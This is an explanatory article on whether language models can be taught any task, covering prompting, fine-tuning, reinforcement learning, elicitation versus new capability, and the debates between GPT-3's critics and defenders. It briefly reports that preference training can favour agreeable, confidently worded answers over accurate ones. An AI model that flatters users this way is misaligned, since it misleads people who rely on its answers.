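# Can language models be taught any task? The critiques, and the gap between a useful tool and general intelligence

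## What teaching a language model a task means

A large language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, that produces text by predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Since 2020, many people have expected that a language model can learn any task through examples, further training or rewards. They have also expected that a model that can do this would be artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system as broadly capable as a human. Critics dispute both claims. Much of the disagreement depends on what "teach" and "task" mean.

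### From predicting text to following instructions

Language models work on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Given some text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives the example of a model that, after "The study found that", might assign 8 per cent to "participants", 6 per cent to "women", 5 per cent to "men" and less to each of thousands of other tokens. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the step.

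The adjustable numbers, called weights, determine these probabilities. They are set during pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. The developer runs the model over trillions of tokens, mostly from the web, has it predict each next token, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the correct next token. Older networks usually learned one job, such as translation, from data that people had labeled for it. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) points out that it was a surprise that models trained only to predict text could handle a vast range of jobs.

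A base model, which has only been through pre-training, continues text and does not reliably answer requests. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model named George W. Bush, then continued with text about an executive order, a gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. Both models produced the fact, and the difference between their responses came from post-training, which covers everything developers do to a model's weights after pre-training.

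### One task, four ways of teaching it

In *Think Before You Classify*, Roumeliotis, Tselikas and Nasiopoulos (2025) tested 14 models on sorting complaints about financial services that consumers had sent to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The models had to put each complaint into one of five categories: credit reporting, debt collection, mortgages and loans, credit cards, or retail banking.

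Prompting is the easiest way to teach the task. The user puts the instruction into the text the model continues, and the model's weights don't change. Roumeliotis and colleagues' prompt listed the five categories, asked for one of them in a fixed format without explanation, and ended with the complaint. It was a zero-shot prompt, meaning that it contained no solved cases. A few-shot prompt would add a handful of complaints with their correct categories. Any benefit from those examples lasts only while they are in the prompt.

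Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. The office collects complaints that its clerks have already sorted and continues training the model to predict the next token, now on text in which each complaint is followed by its correct category. After enough pairs, the model gives the clerks' category without any examples in the prompt. Developers use the same technique on a broader scale to turn a base model into one that follows instructions. For InstructGPT, an early model of that type from OpenAI, annotators wrote roughly 13,000 demonstrations, according to Barolo.

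Clerks can also teach the model by comparing several of its answers and picking the best one. A separate network, the reward model, learns from many such comparisons to give higher scores to answers the clerks would prefer. The developer then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This method is roundabout for sorting complaints, since a correct category exists. It is better suited to reply letters to customers, which have no single correct version, because people can still tell which of two drafts is better. Barolo warns that the method can favour agreeable answers over accurate ones.

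Training on preferences is one form of reinforcement learning, the general name for training by reward. In another form, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a fixed rule replaces the reward model. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) describes this rule as comparing the output with a reference answer. The model might write a paragraph about who owes money to whom and then name a category. If the category matches the clerk's, training makes the whole attempt more likely, including the reasoning. Fine-tuning needs somebody to supply every word of the desired output, whereas here the clerk supplies only a category and the model generates the rest. Some attempts have to succeed, though, or there is nothing to reward.

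Developers usually combine these methods. Lambert lists instruction fine-tuning, preference training and verifiable rewards as the main parts of modern post-training. "Zero-shot" therefore describes the prompt rather than the model's training. The chat models in the complaints experiment had already gone through plenty of post-training.

### What counts as a task

"Sorting complaints" is not yet something a model can pass or fail. A task in the full sense has a set of inputs, a rule for scoring outputs, and a success rate that counts as enough. In symbols, a model has learned the task if

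average of s(x, y) over the inputs x ≥ τ

where x is a complaint, y is the model's output, s gives 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, and τ is the required rate. Change any of these and the answer to "can it be taught?" may change too.

The choice of inputs affects the score. Credit reporting accounts for 56 per cent of the complaints in the original collection, so a program that always answers "credit reporting" scores 56 per cent. Roumeliotis and colleagues drew 200 complaints from each category, and the same program scores 20 per cent on their set. They also removed every complaint longer than 500 characters, so their results hold for short complaints. The average complaint in the collection was 588 characters long, and the longest ran past 20,000.

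The scoring rule matters as much. DeepSeek-V3 often wrapped its answer in extra text, against instructions, and the researchers wrote code to extract the category. An office whose software rejects malformed answers would have counted those as failures. GPT-4o put three complaints under "auto_loan", which was not on the list. Those answers are wrong under the rule, though a clerk would know which category to use.

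A longer list of categories changes the task. Central European University's *44% Accuracy Without a Single Training Example* (2026), an informal test on a course blog, used complaints to the same bureau with 113 categories. Claude Opus 4.6, prompted without examples, got 44 per cent right, up from 36 before the prompt spelled out the distinctions between categories. Guessing would get 0.9 per cent, and a specialised network fine-tuned on 58,000 sorted complaints reached 56.6. Claude was right every time on "Fraud or scam" and never on "Deposits and withdrawals". Some of the bureau's labels follow an internal filing convention that nobody could work out from the name. One blog test of two quite different systems cannot show whether prompting or fine-tuning is better in general, but it does show that learning an office's own conventions can be a large part of a task.

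Whether a model has been taught a task also depends on how accurate it needs to be. The best model in the five-category experiment, OpenAI's o1, scored 77.7 per cent, nearly four times the chance level, but it still misclassified 223 out of 1,000 complaints. Roumeliotis and colleagues call anything above 70 per cent a remarkable result for an experiment, but doubt that it is good enough for real use.

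The score required for success can determine which teaching methods count as working. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey* (2025) tested how well models sorted open answers from a German survey. A fine-tuned GPT model scored 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1 that balances false assignments against missed ones, while few-shot prompting scored about 0.71. Only fine-tuning would meet a threshold of 0.8, and neither method would meet 0.9.

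### Elicitation, and teaching in the strict sense

A model that sorts complaints better after training may have gained a new ability, which is teaching in the strict sense. Or it may already have been able to distinguish the categories, and training only made it do so reliably, which is elicitation. Lambert compares the base model to the chassis of a racing car, from which a good team gets more speed over a season without replacing it. He thinks the comparison fits light post-training but fits less well when developers spend heavily on reinforcement learning.

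In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) define a model's "accessible support" as the set of behaviours it can practically produce within given limits on attempts, search and computing. Training counts as elicitation if it makes behaviours in this set more frequent, and as capability creation, their term for teaching in the strict sense, if it enlarges the set. They reject the assumption that fine-tuning on examples only elicits behaviours while reinforcement learning discovers new ones.

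Their mathematics explains why reward training so often elicits. Developers commonly penalise the model for drifting from its starting point, and under that penalty the best achievable probabilities are

q(y|x) = p₀(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here p₀ is the probability of output y before training, R is the reward, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Training multiplies each output's original probability by a factor that depends on its reward, so an output that starts at zero stays at zero. Suppose that for some complaint the model starts with a probability of 1 per cent for the right category and 50 per cent for a particular wrong one, that the right answer has a reward of 1 and the wrong one 0, and that β is 0.2. Training multiplies the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by e⁵, about 148, which makes the right answer roughly three times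 as likely as the wrong one. The model would do much better on a test, but this would still be elicitation.

Fine-tuning can create new behaviours. Li and Liu argue that demonstrations from a stronger model or a long search may include behaviours that the model would never have produced by itself. Reinforcement learning can also create new behaviours if it explores far enough from the model's usual outputs.

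The definition fits complaint sorting awkwardly. With five possible outputs, any model will hit the right category sooner or later by luck, so the right answer is always within reach. What one wants to know is whether the model has a rule that works across complaints. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, offer a measure closer to that. They begin from the difficulty that a hidden ability and a missing one can look identical before training, since both give the same score. The difference lies in how much the training data has to supply:

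EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L_test)

For each training complaint, ℓᵢ is the model's loss just before it trains on that complaint. The loss is high when the model gave the correct category a low probability. L_test is the finished model's average loss on complaints outside the training set. The sum estimates how much generalisable information, in bits, has passed from the data into the weights. A latent ability may need very few examples to surface, while a new one requires information the model does not yet have. If the clerks had assigned categories at random, the sum would be near zero, because the training complaints would not help the model categorise the next one.

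### Four questions that get run together

"Can a language model learn this?" may be a question about representation, that is, whether any setting of the weights solves the task. Keller and Eisenmann note that deep networks can approximate any continuous function, so for something like complaint sorting such a setting almost certainly exists, though its existence does not help anyone find it.

Even if some network could represent a task perfectly well, training may not find that network with the data available. Roumeliotis and colleagues could draw on about 162,400 sorted complaints, but a small firm with fifty complaints and its own filing conventions may have no practical way to teach a model to sort them.

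A model can also succeed in training and fail on new cases. The complaints in the five-category experiment date mostly from the year to March 2021, and a model that handled all of them might still fail on complaints about a payment product launched later. Small changes in wording can also cause failures. Keller and Eisenmann recount a 2023 test by Ullman in which GPT-3.5, by now an old model, correctly inferred that someone holding a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" would believe it contained chocolate, and then wrongly inferred the same belief when the bag was transparent.

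Finally, reliability depends on the use as well as the model. Models misfiled debt-collection complaints most often, usually under credit reporting. An office that cares mainly about debt collection would not see this problem in the average of 77.7 per cent. The same average might be acceptable where a clerk checks every result anyway.

A no to one of these questions means a no to the later ones, but a yes does not guarantee another yes. If no setting of the weights solves the task, training cannot find one, and a model that fails on new cases will not be reliable on them. But it is a mistake to conclude from "networks can approximate anything" that training will find the right weights. A critic makes the reverse mistake by treating a failure on reworded cases as proof that no such network could do the task.

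### From many tasks to any task, and on to general intelligence

The argument that language models can be taught any task is an induction from the many tasks they have already learned, most of which nobody had in mind when designing them. Its strength depends on whether those tasks are a fair sample of the rest. They may not be, because people naturally start with tasks that have plenty of text behind them and answers that somebody can check. The claim also has to be limited to tasks with a pattern to learn, since no method can teach a model to predict categories that clerks assign at random. Anyone making the claim should state the data and success rate they assume.

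Whether general intelligence follows from "any task is learnable" depends on what "any task" means. It could mean that someone can produce a model for each task, or that one model can do them all. Under the first meaning, an office might own a thousand excellent fine-tuned sorting models and still need people to define the next task and label the data for it.

Whether that falls short of general intelligence depends on the definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) contrasts definitions based on performance across tasks with those based on how efficiently a system learns skills it was not prepared for. A single model that had learned every task would meet a performance definition more or less automatically, but it would not meet an efficiency definition if each new skill took 58,000 examples.

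ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, takes the efficiency view. It grants that AI can automate many valuable tasks but denies that skill at tasks is a good proxy for intelligence, since a developer with unlimited training data can "buy" skill. François Chollet, who devised the puzzles, similarly said in a February 2024 statement, which Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, that usefulness across known, fixed scenarios does not require intelligence.

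A critic can therefore reject either inference and accept the other. One critic may hold that a model able to learn every human task would be generally intelligent, but that today's networks will never get that far. If a new model learns a task this critic called impossible, the result weakens the critic's position. It doesn't affect the position of a critic who already accepted that the task was learnable and denies only that learning it and all the others would amount to general intelligence.

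## Teaching by examples in the prompt, 2020–2021

Much of the expectation that one model could do any task dates from May 2020, when OpenAI described GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion weights. Until then, teaching a language model a new task usually meant fine-tuning it on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown and colleagues (2020) observed that people can usually learn a task from a few examples or a simple instruction, and they tested whether a large enough model could do the same.

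### GPT-3 and the few-shot prompt

Brown and colleagues' few-shot prompts typically held 10 to 100 solved examples, followed by one unsolved case. In the arithmetic tests, an example was a question such as "What is 48 plus 76?" and its answer. The same model also translated, answered trivia questions and unscrambled words, with only the prompt changing between tasks. It beat models fine-tuned for the task on some tests and was far behind them on others.

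The arithmetic results gave both enthusiasts and critics something to point to:

| Few-shot task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 100% |
| Two-digit subtraction | 98.9% |
| Three-digit addition | 80.2% |
| Three-digit subtraction | 94.2% |
| Four-digit addition and subtraction | 25–26% |
| Five-digit addition and subtraction | 9–10% |
| Two-digit multiplication | 29.2% |

The next-largest version, with 13 billion weights, got two-digit sums right only about half the time. The improvement between the two models made it reasonable to expect that a still larger one would handle four and five digits. But the column method that children learn works for numbers of any length, and someone who had mastered it would not drop from 100 per cent accuracy on two-digit sums to 10 per cent on five-digit ones.

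Brown and colleagues noticed that the wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, and took this as a sign that the model was calculating. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a model that had memorised single-digit sums and applied them column by column would also drop carries.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, who tried GPT-3 in June 2020, was among the most enthusiastic early users. He described prompting as a new kind of programming, in which the user says what they want in ordinary language, and wondered whether anyone still needed fine-tuning. He also saw GPT-3 as support for the "scaling hypothesis", the idea that simple networks become steadily more intelligent as developers make them larger and train them on more varied data.

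Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learned a task from the examples or recognised one it had already met in pre-training. Evidence from translation suggests recognition. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), cited by Gwern, found that GPT-3 translated French better from the bare labels "French:" and "English:" than from the ten-example prompt in the original paper. If the examples had been teaching the model French, it should have done worse without them. They seem mostly to have indicated which task to do, and in this case they did that badly. Few-shot prompting therefore looks less like a way to teach any task than a way to elicit abilities the model already gained in pre-training.

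### The octopus and the parrot

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. They defined meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker uses it to convey, which usually concerns something outside language.

They made the case with a thought experiment. Two English speakers live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns the patterns in the messages so well that it can cut the cable and answer one islander in the other's place. It can manage small talk, and when the islander describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it can get away with a compliment. Then she writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks.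 The octopus cannot help, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with anything in the world.

The argument about meaning is hard to test, because a critic can always say that a model answered correctly without understanding. But Bender and Koller also drew a conclusion about performance, which GPT-3 soon contradicted. In an appendix, they asked GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, to complete "Three plus five equals". It failed, and they argued that no pure language model could solve the problem. GPT-3, also trained only on text, added two-digit numbers without a mistake.

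The argument assumes that the messages contain too little for the octopus to work out a useful answer, which is doubtful. Li and colleagues (2022) later trained a small network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They found a representation of the board inside it, and when they altered this representation, the network's predicted moves changed to match. A network can therefore recover at least some of the situation behind the symbols, although an Othello board is much simpler than the island and bear in the thought experiment.

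*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, gave the objection its best-known name. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. They argued that a language model joins sequences of words according to how likely they are to combine, "without any reference to meaning", and that readers supply the meaning themselves. The paper was mainly a warning about cost, bias and deception. It is little help in predicting which tasks a larger model will fail, so later test scores are weak evidence for or against it.

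### Grape juice and other everyday problems

In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an August 2020 article for *Technology Review*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis looked for specific failures by giving GPT-3 the beginnings of everyday stories. In one, somebody with a bad cold absentmindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, cannot smell anything wrong, and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead."

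They sorted such failures into errors in biological, physical, social and practical reasoning, errors in tracking objects and people, and non sequiturs. Across the 157 tests, they counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers.

Marcus and Davis asked OpenAI for access to GPT-3 but did not get it, so they relied on someone else's access and kept their sample small. They also screened questions beforehand using AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on a fine-tuned version of GPT-3. According to Gwern, the researcher Douglas Summers-Stay gave GPT-3 itself the questions that the game had failed, and it solved half of them.

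The prompts were also flawed as tests, because GPT-3 was a base model and continued stories rather than treating them as exam questions. Gwern pointed out that including an irrelevant detail in a prompt implies that it matters, because details in human writing normally do. A cold that stops the hero from smelling his drink is the sort of detail an author plants before a poisoning. The grape-juice answer may therefore reflect a reasonable guess about the genre rather than ignorance about juice.

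### What a failure proves

Gwern summarized the difficulty in one sentence: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." This was not a reply to Marcus and Davis, since the line was already circulating by 18 July 2020, when someone linked to it in *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020), a MetaFilter discussion thread. *GPT-3: Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality* (2020), a blog post from the same month, likewise held that a failure proves only that the prompt did not work.

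One can put the point in symbols. Let a(q) be the model's success rate on new cases when the tester uses prompt and settings q. To say that the model can do the task by prompting is to say that

max over q of a(q) ≥ τ

where τ is again the required success rate. Testing one prompt gives a(q) for a single q. If that number is low, the maximum may still be high.

This was a practical worry. GPT-3 scored below chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, but Gwern reports that better prompts brought it above 70 per cent. Writing numbers with commas greatly improved its arithmetic, because the commas changed how the software split the digits into tokens.

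Settings could also hide an ability. The "temperature" controls how random the choice of each token is, and at zero the software always picks the most probable one. If a wrong answer is slightly more probable than the right one, the model will give the wrong answer every time. *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, an online discussion, includes a report that this had happened in some of the failures people were sharing. Generating many answers at a higher temperature and ranking them by probability could recover the right one.

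Taken strictly, though, Gwern's slogan would make any claim about what a model can do impossible to refute, since there is always another prompt to try. But in his own work he tested GPT-3 on parity, which means telling whether a count is odd or even, and looked at the probabilities behind its output. The two possible answers stayed at almost exactly 50:50 however many examples he added. A model with some grasp of the task should have begun to favor the right answer. Another prompt might still have worked, but this result is much better evidence that the ability was missing than one wrong answer would be.

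So a critic who says that a model cannot do something by prompting needs to try several sensible prompts and settings, see where the answers go wrong, and test enough cases to estimate how often it fails. Gwern asked for most of this in 2020. A critic who says only that the model is unreliable in ordinary use needs to show less. Failure on a natural first prompt is the right evidence for that claim, because an ordinary user will not try twenty prompts.

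### What a success proves

Correct answers need the same care. If a defender of the model keeps rewording a yes-or-no question until the correct answer appears, a model that guesses at random will give it within five attempts about 97 per cent of the time (1 − (1/2)⁵). The defender has to settle on a prompt first and then test it on new cases, because otherwise the person choosing among the outputs is supplying the knowledge.

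A model may also answer correctly from memory. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for their three-digit problems and found only 17 of 2,000 additions and 2 of 2,000 subtractions, so GPT-3 had not simply recalled the answers. They also tried to remove test questions from the training data more broadly, but a bug left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much.

A model may still depend on familiar material even when a search finds no exact matches between the test problems and its training data. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of the research, reports that success at arithmetic closely tracks how often the numbers involved appear in text. GPT-3 generally did poorly on large numbers but could manage sums like 12345678 + 87654321, whose digit sequences people often type. Such a model has learned more than a list of answers, but it hasn't learned addition.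 Anyone claiming that a model has learned addition would need to test it on random numbers, preferably longer than any that are common in text.

Once a question that a model failed is published on the web, later models may train on both the question and the criticism. Marcus raised this possibility in 2022 and noted that nobody outside the companies could check, because the training sets were secret. He had no evidence that it had happened. Still, a later model's success on a published question is only weak evidence that it can solve that kind of problem. New questions of the same kind would be a fair test for both sides.

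### Two exchanges in 2022

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued that Marcus's criticisms follow a pattern. Someone releases a model, Marcus finds simple tasks that it fails and says they require true intelligence, a larger model does those tasks, and the critics move on to new ones. Alexander took six prompts that GPT-3 had failed in 2020 and ran them on the 2022 version. It got four right and one wrong, and its answer to the other was questionable.

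Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, responded by rerunning the whole list with duplicates removed. Of 80 prompts, they counted 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers. The success rate had risen from 45 to 50 per cent, and they found the answers less bizarre than before. Some answers had got worse, however. When asked how many frogs are on a log if there are six, two leave and three join, GPT-3 gave the correct answer of seven in 2020 but answered five in 2022. Alexander had tested only old failures, so he could not have caught this.

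His result also fits theirs better than it seems. If the 2022 model had a 50% chance of getting each of his six prompts right, it would get four or more right about a third of the time.

Davis and Marcus's count also has weaknesses. They graded the answers to their own questions and used one sample for each. They graded strictly, marking a failure when the model advised a diner without a soup spoon to ask the waiter for one and added that a fork would do if there were none. Davis described a further set of his tests, *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure", and left out about ten correct answers to one story. This is an honest way to illustrate a weakness, but it can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

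In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus granted that models had probably become more likely to answer any given example correctly. He considered it more important whether the same general kinds of failure recurred than whether models still failed on the particular strings he and Davis had tested. He expected the failures to recur because the systems still lacked any model of how the world works. He offered Alexander a bet that, given a day with the coming GPT-4, he and Davis would find "lots of examples" of failure in physical, temporal and causal reasoning.

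It was a safer bet than it sounds, because a determined tester can, given a day, find mistakes in any system that makes them, and people make them too. Alexander could therefore be right that larger models keep passing the old tests while Marcus was right that he could keep finding new failures. Only an error rate would separate their views, such as how many of a hundred new physical-reasoning questions, written before a model comes out, it gets wrong. Marcus came close to this when he allowed that GPT-4 might make fewer glaring mistakes per attempt and take three paragraphs to break instead of one. He had then conceded a good part of Alexander's claim about ability, but nothing about trustworthiness, which he cared about more.

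The computer scientist Scott Aaronson published on his blog a letter from the cognitive scientist Steven Pinker about whether larger models would avoid these blunders and what was at stake if they did. Pinker separated the engineering question from the scientific question of whether people produce language the way GPT-3 does. GPT-3's failures of common sense are evidence against this, and so is the amount of training it needed. It was trained on half a trillion words, or roughly 10,000 years of continuous speech, whereas a child needs about three years. A later model could pass every Marcus–Davis test without answering the objection about training.

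Pinker doubted, as a matter of engineering, that scale would remove the blunders. He added that removing them would not bring anyone nearer to AGI, because he considers the idea of a general intelligence meaningless. This distinction is useful because a critic can keep the psychological claim even if the practical one proves wrong. It also means that the failures are weaker evidence of limits on what engineers might build than readers of the 2020 article probably assumed. Pinker's practical evidence soon became outdated. He remarked that no one was using GPT-3 to answer email or write an article or a legal brief, except to show how well it could imitate one, but people now use language models for all three.

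### Which failures lasted

By 2022, the newer GPT-3 no longer failed on several of the original examples. Its answers correctly reflected that clothes left at the dry cleaner's are still there, that stirring lemonade with a cigarette leaves ash in it, and that a table wider than the doorway has to be turned. But it still had a lawyer wear a bathing suit to court, as the 2020 version had. Testing a 2026 model on the same list would show little, because the prompts and their gradings have been on the web for years and the model may have been trained on them.

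Addition is a better test of what persists, because anyone can generate problems that no one has written down before. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave seven systems, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 100 random additions at every length from 1 to 100 digits, and asked for just the answer. As before, accuracy fell as the numbers grew. The decline was not always steady, but every model working without a tool fell well below 100 per cent, and most of the systems already made a noticeable share of errors at 20 digits.

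In most of the errors, the model either misaligned the two numbers, as if one had slipped a few places, or misjudged whether to carry in a column that adds up to 9 or 10. These two kinds of error account for 92.4 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9 per cent of Claude's and 62.9 per cent of GPT-5's. GPT-5 also did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, apparently because its software splits numbers into tokens of three digits. This is another form of the token problem that Gwern had worked around with commas.

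For carries, Bie and colleagues found that a simple formula often came close to the data. If the model gets each borderline carry wrong with probability p, independently of the others, it gets a sum with n of them right with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

About a fifth of columns are borderline. If p is 2 per cent, for example, a 20-digit sum with four such columns would avoid carry errors 92 per cent of the time, and a 75-digit sum with fifteen would do so 74 per cent of the time. A model can therefore be good at every step and still be unreliable over a long procedure. This is close to what Marcus meant by a kind of failure that persists after particular examples of it are fixed, although he had everyday reasoning in mind rather than arithmetic.

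Gwern's objection applies here too, since asking for just the answer discourages the model from writing out its working. Bie and colleagues tried several other prompts, but none did significantly better. They also argue that an intelligent system should not depend much on wording when the intent is clear. Results improved most when Gemini 2.5 Pro was allowed to write and run short programs. It then got nearly all the sums right, and the remaining errors came when it did not run a program or miscopied the result.

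## Fine-tuning from 2022: adding ability or drawing it out

Users of GPT-3 had to search for a prompt that worked. This was mostly unnecessary with InstructGPT, which OpenAI made its default model in January 2022. InstructGPT was GPT-3 with further training, first on demonstrations annotators wrote and then on their rankings of the model's outputs. Ouyang and colleagues point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) that the new models had the same architecture as GPT-3 and differed only in their training on human data.

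### InstructGPT and the hope of specifying behaviour

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reported that annotators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. A second stage of training that took little compute seemed to improve answers in a way that a hundredfold increase in size had not. Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) quoted Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying it was important for AI systems to follow their operators' intentions, "stated and unstated". The article added that most people consider honesty and low toxicity, two of OpenAI's aims, to be requirements for any future AGI.

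The preference is weaker evidence of ability than it seems. A base model may continue a question with three more questions, and almost any model that answers will beat it, so the small InstructGPT could win without knowing more than GPT-3. OpenAI itself described the training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts. It reasoned that the training could teach little compared with pre-training, because it used less than 2 per cent as much computing and data. That is a fair argument about the whole range of a model's abilities, but it doesn't settle whether the training taught a particular skill, because 2 per cent of such a vast amount could still contain many lessons on one narrow subject.

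Tuning the model only on customers' tasks also made it worse at some academic language tests, a decline OpenAI called an "alignment tax". The company reduced it by mixing some of the original pre-training data back in.

### A thousand examples

If tuning mostly unlocks abilities, a small amount should be enough. *LIMA* (Zhou et al., 2023) tested this by fine-tuning LLaMA, a Meta base model with 65 billion weights, on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, without a reward model. Raters then compared the resulting model, also called LIMA, with other systems on new prompts. Alpaca 65B, the same base model fine-tuned on 52 times as much data, tended to give worse answers than LIMA. DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human preferences, also tended to give worse answers, but by a smaller margin. Google's Bard gave the better answer 42 per cent of the time. GPT-4 and Claude usually won,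 although GPT-4, when used as the judge, rated LIMA's answer above its own in 19 per cent of cases.

Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model gains nearly all its knowledge and ability in pre-training, and that fine-tuning teaches it which style of answer to give. Their win over Alpaca supports the weaker claim that the quality of examples can matter more than their number. But the prompts included requests for parenting advice, a recipe and a stand-up routine, which a fluent writer can handle without much problem solving. Training on a thousand examples also did not reliably teach the model when to refuse. It responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 in which the user had malicious intent.

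Later work extended the result from style to reasoning, and found that a few examples are enough only if the base model already has an ability for them to bring out. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that fine-tuning on just 29 reasoning traces, the working that the model DeepSeek R1 writes out before its answers, brought out substantial reasoning in a version of Qwen2.5 with 32 billion weights. The versions with 1.5 and 7 billion weights gained little or got worse, even though they became better at predicting traces they had not seen.

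Researchers can also limit how many weights fine-tuning changes, instead of how many examples it uses. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95 per cent. A hundred 32-bit weights hold at most 3,200 bits, as much as 400 letters of plain text. That is too little to teach a model reading comprehension or arithmetic, so most of the ability must have been in the weights that training did not change.

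### Copying a stronger model

In 2023 many developers hoped to catch up with ChatGPT by fine-tuning smaller models on its answers. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) tested this with base models of 1.5 to 13 billion weights. The copies took on ChatGPT's style and persona and followed instructions better, but improved little in factual accuracy, coding or problem solving. Crowd workers had trouble telling the copies from ChatGPT, although tests of those abilities showed a clear difference.

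This also weakens the evidence from InstructGPT and LIMA, since both relied heavily on which answers people preferred. A rater who does not check the facts will reward a confident, well-organised answer even if it is wrong. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that owners of weaker models should look for ways to improve the base model.

Training on the 29 DeepSeek traces has since shown that imitation can improve problem solving. This is compatible with the earlier result because the later student was larger and copied worked solutions, which contain much more than a finished answer. Li and Liu argue that calling the method "mere imitation" doesn't specify what the model is imitating.

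### New facts, and facts in reverse

Facts are a good test of teaching in the strict sense, because nobody can work out an arbitrary fact from general ability. Gekhman and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, asked Google's PaLM 2-M factual questions many times over and counted a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures with different shares of unknown facts. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the ones it already knew. Once it had learned them, it also made more mistakes on other questions, roughly in proportion to the number it had learned. A likely reason is that such training rewards the model for asserting things it has no basis for. Stopping early avoided most of these extra mistakes, but it also left most of the new facts unlearned.

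Language models probably have enough room for new facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimated from controlled datasets that models can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight. At that rate, a model with 7 billion weights could hold 14 billion bits, far more than a company handbook contains. But Yang (2026), in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, calls learning from small, specialised collections of text "highly data-inefficient". He uses a language model to turn the small collection into a large and varied one, then trains on the result. A developer can therefore teach a model new facts, but may have to generate much more text than is needed to state them.

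Even when a model has learned a fact, it may be able to recall it in only one direction. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 and other models on invented facts, such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies". When the training text gave descriptions before names, the largest GPT-3 could supply the name for a description about 97 per cent of the time, but it almost never produced the description when given the name. When the training text gave the name first, the model assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one when prompted with the description. Similarly, GPT-4 could name a real celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but given the parent it named the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time.

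Models could reverse a fact stated in the prompt, but training did not store the fact in a form that worked both ways. This counts against the hope that training a model on a fact is like telling it to a colleague. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva and colleagues, 2024) reduced the problem by also training on reversed text. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen and colleagues, 2025) had a model draw inferences from the training text in its prompt, then added them to the fine-tuning data. Both remedies work, but only by adding the missing direction to the data. The critics were right about how this training generalises, though any who thought developers could not close the gap were wrong.

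### Counting the bits that training adds

In all these results, researchers had to guess from indirect signs whether an ability was new. Donoway and colleagues propose replacing that guess with a measure in bits, excess description length (EDL). EDL is the model's total loss on the training labels, counted when each is first used in training, minus the finished model's loss on the same number of new labels. The loss on a label is −log₂ of the probability the model gave it, so a less probable label adds more bits. Later passes through the same examples add nothing to the training total, though they can improve the finished model.

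Suppose an office sorts complaints into eight categories and trains a model on four labeled complaints. Before training, the model gives every category the same probability, so the first correct label has a probability of 1/8 and takes 3 bits to encode. After training on that complaint, the model gives the next correct label a probability of 1/2, which takes 1 bit. The last two labels take 0.5 bits each, for a total of 5 bits. After further passes through the four complaints, the finished model still takes 0.5 bits to encode each new label, or 2 bits for four. The excess is 5 − 2, or 3 bits.

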